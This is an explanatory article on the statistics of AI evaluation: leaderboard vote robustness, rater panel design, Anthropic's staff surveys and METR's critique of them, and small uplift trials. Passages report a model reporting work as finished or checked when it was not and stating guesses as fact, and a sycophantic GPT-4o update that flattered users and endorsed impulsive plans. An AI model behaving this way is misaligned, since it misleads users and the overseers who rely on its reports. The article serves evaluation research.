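A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if Arena drew another random sample of votes. Removing the worst-case votes tests whether the ranking could change because votes are missing or wrong for reasons connected with their results. Arena's filters discard about a tenth of all votes, and if a filter caught more of one model's losses than its wins, the interval would not reflect the error. The check also identifies votes for staff to read, and it doesn't assume that votes are independent.

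However, the removal count limits the possible damage without estimating how likely it is. A real filter or a change in the voting public would rarely remove the exact two votes whose loss hurts one model most. Someone choosing between two models should look at the interval first. The removal count is more useful when the interval shows a clear lead, because it shows how much selective error would be needed to reverse that lead.

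A small number of votes can also change which models are first when ranks are based on confidence intervals. Under the rule that Huang and colleagues tested, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes changed the group in first place on Chatbot Arena, while Vision Arena took 125 removals and Webdev Arena took 160. Search Arena took only 25, fewer than the 61 needed to replace its leader when models were ranked by score alone.

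These ranks are still sensitive to tiny changes in score, because two models share a rank if their intervals overlap even slightly and have different ranks if they don't. The consequences are usually milder, though. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, the removals let another model join the group in first place, which is a much smaller change than a clear reversal.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested for clear reversals, in which the lower-ranked model finishes far enough ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlap. A clear reversal took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as a simple swap. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, it required removing 19 votes instead of two. These counts are less certain than those for simple swaps because the researchers used a fast approximation for the intervals.

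### When some voters choose at random

Careless voting is a more realistic threat than the loss of two perfectly chosen votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in the same Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

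Random votes pull every win rate towards one half, so that 60% becomes 59%, which brings the scores closer together without favouring any model. The five-place moves were probably due to chance in a part of the table where scores were close. Llama-2-13b-chat had fallen two places when only 5% of the votes were random. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless, and such votes are hard to tell apart from honest disagreement. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated on public Arena data that people can also manipulate these rankings.

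### Are experts' votes more stable?

Changing the leader on MT-bench required removing a larger share of the votes than on any of the public arenas. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 in first place required removing 92 votes, and changing the top five required removing 110. The votes came from 58 expert-level annotators, mostly graduate students, who judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions are the likely reasons for the difference.

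The results from AI judges suggest that the experts are at most part of the explanation. With an AI judge instead of experts, changing the leader took 1.67% of the votes on MT-bench but only 0.02% on Chatbot Arena. Some of that difference comes from the number of models. An average model takes part in a third of the votes on MT-bench, which has six models, but only about 3% on Chatbot Arena, which has 64. For the same gap in points, this alone makes the percentage of votes needed about ten times higher on MT-bench. A wider gap between the top two models would raise it further, whoever was judging.

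The fairest comparison available is between the experts and the AI judge on MT-bench, because both judged answers to the same questions. The experts' ranking withstood the removal of 2.7% of votes, slightly more than the 1.7% for the AI judge's ranking. Measuring the experts' advantage over the public would require both groups to judge the same answers.

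## Is it better to add raters or prompts?

A team with money for 1,500 ratings can hire a few people who each judge many prompts, or many people who each judge a few. It must also decide how many people judge each prompt. If the team wants to compare two models' average scores and has only a few raters, it usually gains most by adding raters, and gains little by collecting several ratings of the same prompt. Repeated ratings are more useful for measuring how much people disagree.

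### Three sources of error

Suppose people compare the answers of model A and model B, and a rating is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise. A's win rate is the average of the ratings, and each rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = true win rate + prompt effect + rater effect + residual.

The prompt effect is positive on prompts that suit A, and the rater effect is positive for people who tend to like A's answers. The residual covers everything else, such as a rater's reaction to one particular answer, or a slip of the finger. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, and the variances of independent quantities add. If every prompt gets the same number of ratings and every rater gives the same number, the error in A's win rate is therefore

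(standard error)² = prompt variance / prompts + rater variance / raters + residual variance / ratings.

Take variance components of 0.04 for prompts, 0.02 for raters and 0.19 for the residual. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single vote between evenly matched models. The square root of 0.02 is 0.14, so one person's long-run win rate for A typically differs from the public's by 14 percentage points. If three raters each judge all 500 prompts, the squared error is

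0.04/500 + 0.02/3 + 0.19/1,500 = 0.00008 + 0.00667 + 0.00013 = 0.00687,

which gives a standard error of 8.3 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from having only three raters. With thirty raters who judge 50 prompts each, the standard error falls to 3.0 points. Someone who treated the 1,500 ratings as independent would report √(0.25/1,500), or 1.3 points.

Other ways of collecting 1,500 ratings give these results:

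| Raters | Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 500 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 1.3 |

With three raters, even unlimited prompts would leave an error of 8.2 points. Their 1,500 ratings carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. An uneven workload increases the error further. If one of the three gives 80% of the ratings and the others give 10% each, the rater term is as large as it would be with one and a half raters sharing the work equally.

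The same arithmetic applies to much larger datasets. If the 143 people behind Anthropic's HH dataset varied as much as the raters in this example, a win rate based on all 338,704 of their conversations would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, while the formula that assumes independent judgments gives 0.09. Arena's early data came from about 90,000 people, who averaged fewer than three votes each, so differences between raters matter much less there unless a small group cast a large share of the votes.

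Even so, small panels are common. In *ImagenHub*, Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) assigned three raters to each of about 30 image models, on test sets of 102 to 197 prompts. They noted that some earlier papers had used a single rater.

### Finding out which component is larger

How much of the variation in scores comes from raters and how much from prompts depends on the task. In school writing tests, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reported that scores became more reliable as each student wrote more essays, with both human and AI markers. The generalizability coefficient is roughly the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between students. With two essays and two markers, it was 0.81 for human markers and 0.71 for AI markers.

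For safety ratings, by contrast, adding judges can reduce error more than adding responses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges decide whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how they reacted to particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. People may not disagree in the same way as AI judges, so these percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to a human panel.

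A team can estimate its own components from a pilot. Suppose many raters each judge 50 different prompts. Their average scores will vary partly because their tastes differ and partly by chance, and with the components above the variance of these averages should be 0.02 + (0.04 + 0.19)/50, or 0.0246. Subtracting the chance part, 0.0046, leaves the rater component. To separate the prompt component from the residual, some prompts need ratings from several people. (Hierarchical models can estimate all the components together.)

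Three raters are too few for such a pilot. If raters' tastes follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their true spread runs from about half to six times the spread observed among the three. A small panel therefore has a large error, and its ratings give only a rough estimate of that error's size.

Cost matters as well. Leaving aside the price of each rating, the error for a given budget is smallest when

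prompts / raters = √((prompt variance × cost of a rater) / (rater variance × cost of a prompt)).

If recruiting and training a rater costs 50 times as much as writing a prompt, the example's variance components give √(0.04 × 50 / 0.02), or ten prompts per rater. The cost ratio could be much higher for biologists or security researchers, which helps explain why expert panels are small, but the higher cost doesn't make their verdicts more precise.

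### Leniency cancels, but taste does not

Some raters are generally harsher than others, but this doesn't change the gap between two models when the same people judge both. If a harsh rater takes one point off every score on a five-point scale, model A drops from 4.2 to 3.2 and model B from 4.0 to 3.0, so A still leads by 0.2. If the harsh rater judges only A, and a rater who doesn't take off the point judges B, B appears to lead by 0.8.

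A taste for one model's style does not cancel. If a rater likes long answers and A writes long ones, A gains from that rater and B doesn't, however many prompts the rater judges. The textbook chapter Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* accordingly leaves leniency out of the error that affects rankings:

relative error = (model × prompt variance) / prompts + (model × rater variance) / raters + remaining variance / (prompts × raters).

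Here "model × rater" means how much raters differ in which models they favour, and every rater judges every prompt. In the worked example, each rating was a choice between A and B, so raters' leniency had no effect and the 0.02 reflects only differences in which model they preferred.

Safety verdicts often depend on a model's absolute score, such as whether fewer than 2% of its answers are harmful, so a strict panel could fail a model that a lenient panel would pass. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI raters, distinguishes relative error, which can reorder the things being rated, from absolute error, which also includes shifts common to all of them. A panel large enough to rank two models may therefore be too small to certify either.

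In a study of translation systems, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found that having the same person judge every system's translation of a document made rankings far more stable than assigning translations to raters freely. For English to German, it roughly doubled their stability. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. This balances out a rater's general harshness but not, for example, strictness about legal prose.

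ImagenHub's raters scored each model separately so that old scores could be reused when new models arrived. This saves money, but if new people rate the new models, any difference in leniency between the old and new raters affects the comparison. Riley and colleagues tested a partial remedy, subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. It helped most in studies that had not shared the work well among raters.

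### Why one rating per document was enough

Riley and colleagues also tested whether it is better to use a fixed number of ratings to rate many documents once or half as many documents twice. They had 181 documents, translated by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, counting one human translation per language pair as a system. Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings.

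Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that a repeat of a study would keep the same order for every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original. The differences in the repeat don't have to be significant, but a single reversed pair counts as a failure. A study too small to find any significant difference would pass automatically, but this weakness mattered little here because some of the systems were far apart.

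Rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. In the error formula, the two designs differ only in the prompt term, which halves when the number of documents doubles. The residual and rater terms are equal because both designs had the same number of ratings and drew on the same pool of translators. A second rating per document helps an average score if it brings in people who would otherwise not have taken part, but giving those people new documents also brings them in.

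Organisers of information retrieval tests have made a similar choice. According to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but judges checked only the first so that the budget would cover more topics.

Riley and colleagues warn that a method can make rankings more repeatable but less accurate. On the English–Chinese data, studies in which a few people did most of the rating were more stable than studies that shared it evenly, while on the English–German data, even sharing was more stable. The team recommends sharing the work evenly and training raters to reduce differences between them. Its data didn't cover more than three ratings per document or untrained raters.

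### Why other studies favour 100 ratings

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that, at a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible than collecting a few ratings on each of many items.

Riley and colleagues studied people who judged systems' output, whereas Homan and colleagues simulated models that produce ratings themselves, as a toxicity filter does. In these simulations, the better model is the one whose ratings are closer to people's. Homan and colleagues fitted distributions to existing data, including 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each. They then simulated a model A whose ratings followed the human distribution exactly, and a slightly distorted model B, and checked how easily a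 test could detect that A was better.

The advantage of many ratings per item comes largely from the metric, mean absolute error, which averages the distance between the model's average rating and people's average rating on each item. When both averages rest on few ratings, even a perfect model will appear to differ from the public. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and typically vary by 0.2 on a given item, and that model A's true average is correct while model B's is off by 0.05. With one rating per item, noise hides most of this difference, and B's expected distance is only about 0.004 larger than A's. With 100 ratings per item, it is about 0.028 larger. Adding items makes the estimate of the 0.004 gap more precise but doesn't make the gap bigger.

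Homan and colleagues got a different answer when they counted the items on which A was closer to the human average than B. With this metric, which they call "wins", it was better to have more items and fewer ratings of each. A small error in an item's average often leaves the winner unchanged, so further ratings of that item add less.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The study compared accuracy, or how often a model matches the most common human answer, with total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match people's. The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference was significant, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

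| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When models were compared on accuracy, one or two ratings per item were usually enough. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 comments, but only 41% of the time with 100 ratings on each of 25. With 100 ratings per comment, both models nearly always match the majority, and 25 comments give few chances for their scores to differ. The exception was the question with 12 categories, where a few ratings may not show which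 answer is most common.

Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the balance between items and raters per item suits the metric. Using more than ten raters per item makes sense for measuring the range of opinion, but it would be a poor choice for someone who only wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer on average.

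### A test with one tweet

Dividing the totals in the table by the ratings per item shows that some tests had very few items. The best total-variation test for DICES used six conversations and the one for tweets in 12 categories used a single tweet, which are too few to choose between two models.

The simulations favour tests with few items and many raters because the weaker model's errors are spread over all the items, so almost any item can reveal them. But real models often fail on particular kinds of prompt. If a model gives dangerous answers to 5% of prompts, a test with ten prompts will miss the problem about 60% of the time, however many people read each answer. With 60 prompts, that falls to about 5%. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge in *Forest vs Tree* that they did not explore other kinds of error or check their results against newly collected ratings. The finding that some metrics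 need many ratings per item is probably sound, but the exact numbers in the table are a weak guide to how many prompts a safety test needs.

### When the same people rate many prompts

The simulations so far also treat ratings of different items as independent, as if each person rated only one. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. They resampled real ratings from datasets that identify each rater, made a weaker model by randomly altering a share of the responses, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 100 ratings per item.

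In DICES, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers compared two ways of resampling these ratings. One drew a panel of raters and kept it for every conversation. The other drew raters afresh for each conversation, which hides the fact that a strict person is strict throughout. In the toxicity data, 17,280 people had rated comments in batches of 20, so the researchers either kept the same raters throughout a batch or redrew them for each comment. The budgets needed to detect a model with 20% of its responses altered were:

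| Data and metric | Ratings needed, raters redrawn for each item | Ratings needed, same raters kept |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, wins | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, wins | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Ignoring who gave each rating therefore made the tests appear to need only a half to a fifth as many ratings as they did. These fractions are rough because the researchers tried only nine budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. The error formula would lead one to expect an underestimate, since treating ratings as independent divides the rater variance by the number of ratings instead of the number of raters.

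Keeping raters also raised the best number of ratings per item for some metrics. With 30% of responses altered, the best number for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. For accuracy on the toxicity data, one rating per comment was still best. The difference depends largely on how many people take part. When one panel rates everything, as in DICES, one rating per conversation means a single person judges the whole test. When each batch has its own raters, 5,000 ratings at one per comment come from 250 people. A study should therefore report how many people took part as well as how many rated each prompt.

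### Disagreement about safety

When raters disagree about a translation, it is often reasonable to treat the disagreement as noise around a correct score. But people may disagree about safety because they hold different values or face different risks, and an average can hide this. Suppose 30% of the public would call an answer unsafe. The majority of a five-person panel will call it safe 84% of the time, and the margin of error on the panel's percentage is about 40 points. With 100 raters the margin is 9 points, which is enough to show that a substantial minority objects. The large numbers of ratings in the simulations make sense for detecting such minorities.

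If groups of people differ systematically, the mix of raters matters as well as their number, since enlarging a skewed panel does not remove its bias. Researchers built the DICES dataset to study such differences. *GRASP* (2023), which analyses how disagreement relates to raters' backgrounds, reports that the designers aimed for roughly equal numbers in 12 groups, combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. With 123 raters, that leaves about ten per group. If raters within a group varied as much as in the worked example, the difference between two groups' average scores would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of conversations. Even this panel, which is very large for AI evaluation, could therefore reveal large differences between groups but would miss many moderate ones.

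*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings on 1,340 conversations across two versions of the dataset. It acknowledges that this is arguably a small number of conversations, and that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed questions. Repeated ratings can help separate them. If someone judges the same answer twice, weeks apart, and changes their mind at random, the disagreement is at least partly noise. Disagreement is more likely to reflect a shared view when members of a group consistently object to the same answers.

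A safety team that needs to find rare failures and measure disagreement could split its budget. It could first collect one or two ratings on each of many prompts, from as many people as it can afford, and then have a large and varied panel rate the answers that drew objections. The team should judge those answers only by the panel's ratings. The answers were selected because of the early objections, so counting those objections too would make the answers look worse than they are.

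## Can a survey of a few staff settle whether a model is safe?

A survey of a few staff can't settle whether a model is safe, although it can turn up a reason to delay a release. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. The small sample limited what the survey could show, but the wording of the question and the handling of the replies limited it more.

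### How five of 16 became none

A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that developers could no longer check new models properly. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this ability out, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. In one test it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. On a set of small research tasks the model scored 0.61, when a score below 0.60 would have let Anthropic rule the threshold out. High scores on short, well-defined tasks don't show whether the model could do a researcher's whole job.

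Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

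Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, so there was some reason to follow up. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

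That count was wrong. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the Anthropic risk report that relied on the survey and reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

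Anthropic didn't treat the survey as conclusive. It called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks, one of two safeguards its policy required for a model that crossed the threshold. The other was already in place, so a wrong verdict would have mattered less. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was justified under these safeguards but that the system for making such decisions had broken down.

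### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rated the survey's sample size a minor issue and considered two other problems more serious.

| Problem | METR's rating | METR's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer covered every chance below 50% | Significant | Add an option such as "below 1%", or accept any percentage |
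| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Track other evidence, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long |
| The wording may have encouraged low estimates | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk | Minor | None specific |

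Surveying more people would not fix the first problem, which is that the answer "unlikely" doesn't show how low each person puts the chance. If all 16 people put the chance of the model reaching the threshold at 1%, all 16 would choose "unlikely". They would give the same answer if they all put it at 45%, which is nearly an even chance. In a survey of 1,000 people, all 1,000 would choose "unlikely" in both cases.

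METR was concerned about the survey's wording. The title named the safety level at stake, and the main question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Such cues could lead an undecided respondent to choose the lower answer. METR didn't measure this effect, and it may have been small.

Following up only with people who gave a particular answer can distort the count even when nobody pressures them. Suppose four of 16 people really think replacement is likely, but one of them misreads the question and answers "unlikely", while two of the other 12 misread it and answer "likely". The first count is five. Speaking to everyone would correct it to four, but speaking only to those five would reduce it to three, because nobody would correct the mistaken "unlikely". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured its staff, though METR saw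 only summaries of the conversations.

METR also objected to the argument that Anthropic based on the survey. AI might speed up research dramatically without completely replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people choose which questions to study. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher would not rule out such a speedup.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The record of public use is good evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

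### What none, one and five answers can show

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when nobody gives a particular answer. If the share p is zero, √(p(1 − p)/n) is also zero, which would mean that a survey of 16 people had measured the whole company's views without error.

A better approach is to calculate how common a view could be and still not appear in the sample. If 17% of technical staff held it, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶). A result of 0 of 16 is therefore compatible with up to about 17% of technical staff holding the view.

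The Wilson interval works well for the other results. It includes every true share p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Five of 16 is an observed share of 31%. If the true share were 14%, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, and 31% would be about two standard errors away, so 14% is the lower end of the interval.

| Result | Observed share | Compatible share of staff |
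|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up as reported: 0 of 16 | 0% | up to 17% |
| Opus 4.6, if the missing answer had been "likely": 1 of 16 | 6% | 1% to 28% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers: 5 of 16 | 31% | 14% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, "already a replacement": 1 of 18 | 6% | 1% to 26% |

(The first row gives only an upper limit, and a Wilson interval would extend it to 19%.) The follow-up conversations moved the estimate by 31 percentage points, more than sampling error usually would. Someone trying to learn what Anthropic's staff thought would therefore need to know how the company handled those five replies as well as how many people it asked.

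All these ranges assume a random sample, but Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles after earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. It acknowledged that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

In such a small group, one answer can also change the average a lot. The same staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 answered and only one person said 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%.

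### An error that everyone shares

The ranges in the table describe how many staff hold an opinion, not how likely the opinion is to be correct. If 5% of staff think a model can replace a researcher, that doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that it can.

A larger survey would not remove an error that all the respondents share, just as more votes do not remove a bias from Arena's scores. Suppose each person's estimate of the chance of replacement contains a shared error and a personal one, each typically 20 percentage points. The average of 16 estimates would then typically be off by 20.6 points, and the average of 1,600 by 20.0.

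Anthropic's staff could easily have all made the same error. They worked for the company whose model they were judging, used similar tools, and had to make a hard guess about what the model would do with tools that didn't exist yet. The same model that reached a 427-fold speedup managed only 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffolding, so people who knew only the standard setup might well have underestimated what a better one could do.

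Survey errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR based its doubts about such surveys partly on its own 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Anthropic's staff used much better models on different work, so these figures may not apply to them. But if they also overestimated how much AI helped them, the survey would have overstated Opus 4.6's capabilities, and the verdict that it fell short would be more likely to be right than METR's criticism suggests.

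### From surveys to everyday use

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar survey of 18 staff on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but this time it left the numbers unchanged.

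The results for Opus 4.6 (0 of 16) and Mythos Preview (1 of 18) are not directly comparable, because only the first came after follow-up. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people had given Opus 4.6 at least an even chance. For Mythos Preview it was five of 18, if the one person counted above was not among the four who gave it an even chance. The share fell by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 31 points. Yet Anthropic's combined measure of benchmark scores put Mythos Preview above the company's previous trend. Surveys this small could easily miss a large improvement in a model.

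The threshold had also changed. It now covered a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. The old question of whether a model could replace a junior researcher was still useful for the first part, because a model that can't do that can't replace the entire staff. The second part needed different evidence. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, because research also depends on computing power. Surveying more staff would make the fourfold estimate more precise but wouldn't test that calculation.

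Anthropic gave more weight to its everyday experience of using Mythos Preview. The official responsible for its safety policy talked with employees, watched them work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them. Such a judgment draws on far more experience than a questionnaire, but it is hard for outsiders to check and can suffer from the same selective attention. When employees credited the model with major research contributions, Anthropic investigated and found them smaller than claimed or different in kind. It acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduced some selection bias.

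By June, Anthropic no longer based its verdict on a count of staff opinions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, again put most weight on everyday use, but it also drew examples from a sample of 886 uses. In 41 of them the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. The first rate is 4.6%, with a 95% range of 3.4% to 6.2% if the uses were independent. That estimate is far more precise than any from the surveys, and outsiders can examine the published examples. But Anthropic didn't give an equivalent rate for its human researchers, so these failures show the model's weaknesses and don't show how far it was from replacing anyone.

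Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, added a test with a clear passing mark. In CoBench, a model gets a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The February survey had no passing mark. Anthropic had said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" for a model that crossed the threshold, so it was unclear in advance whether five of 16 would count as many.

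Informal judgment still plays a part in these decisions. In September, Anthropic still described everyday use as the most important factor. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, several tests and an interview with one member of an Anthropic research team.

Other developers have put more weight on automated tests when judging whether a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-5 included reproducing code changes that the company's engineers had made. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Such tests avoid the problems of surveying staff, but they can run out of difficult tasks, as Anthropic's did.

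### When a few uneasy testers were right

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, despite the doubts of a few testers, and later had to withdraw it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

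Before the launch, the update had done well in automated tests and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results from users over the vague concerns of a few experts. It completed the launch on 25 April, began to reverse the update three days later, and afterwards called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

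OpenAI said that only a small number of users had tried the update, but even a small share of ChatGPT's users would far outnumber OpenAI's expert testers. More users would not have helped much, because the A/B tests measured whether people liked the new version, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI also thought that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. With 100,000 users per version, a test could measure the difference in approval to within about half a percentage point, but higher approval could still be a symptom of sycophancy.

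This case shows why a developer shouldn't simply count objections. If one tester finds a conversation in which the model encourages a dangerous plan, the fault exists, even if 15 others saw nothing wrong. The case doesn't show that a few testers are generally more reliable than many users, because testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and companies have little reason to publish accounts of those launches.

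A small group's failure to report a fault is weaker evidence than a report of one. If each tester has a 10% chance of noticing a fault, 16 testers working independently will all miss it 19% of the time. The chance is higher if they tend to miss the same faults.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. For that to work, someone has to find out what prompted the concern. OpenAI could have asked its uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and checked whether the new version flattered people more often than the old one. Anthropic might likewise have learned more by asking its five dissenters for tasks on which to test Opus 4.6 than by treating their answers as votes to confirm or reclassify.

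## Can small trials and expert tests rule out danger?

Small trials and expert tests can rule out a very large danger, but usually not a moderate one. A trial with ten people per group will miss most effects that would worry a developer. If ten people try to write a dangerous plan with a model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be one in four.

### What the tests are for

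In an uplift trial, the comparison group usually has the internet but not the model. In expert testing, also called red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate how much it gave them. Anthropic runs most of these tests on a version of the model without its usual refusals, to find out what someone who got past the safeguards could do.

The results help Anthropic decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first is roughly the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The second is the ability to help expert teams develop new and far more destructive ones.

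In the May 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people worked for up to two days, and an outside firm graded the results. Anthropic distinguished between rule-out tests, in which a poor score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and rule-in tests, in which a good score shows that it has one. It associated human trials mainly with rule-in tests. After all its tests, Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 had not reached the level where it could help state-backed teams, but it could not rule out significant help to people with basic training. It released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

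### What ten people per group can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose ten people with a model and ten without it each receive a score for their work. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

√(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45.

To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 2.10 standard errors. (The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because the study has to estimate the spread of scores from only twenty people.) For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gap has to be another 0.86 standard errors higher, which makes it

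(2.10 + 0.86) × 0.45 = 1.3 standard deviations.

With a gap that large, the average person with the model would do better than about 90% of the people without it. Smaller effects can still matter, and a trial of this size would usually miss them:

| People per group | Gap with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 standard deviations | 11% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 18% |
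| 30 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 94% |

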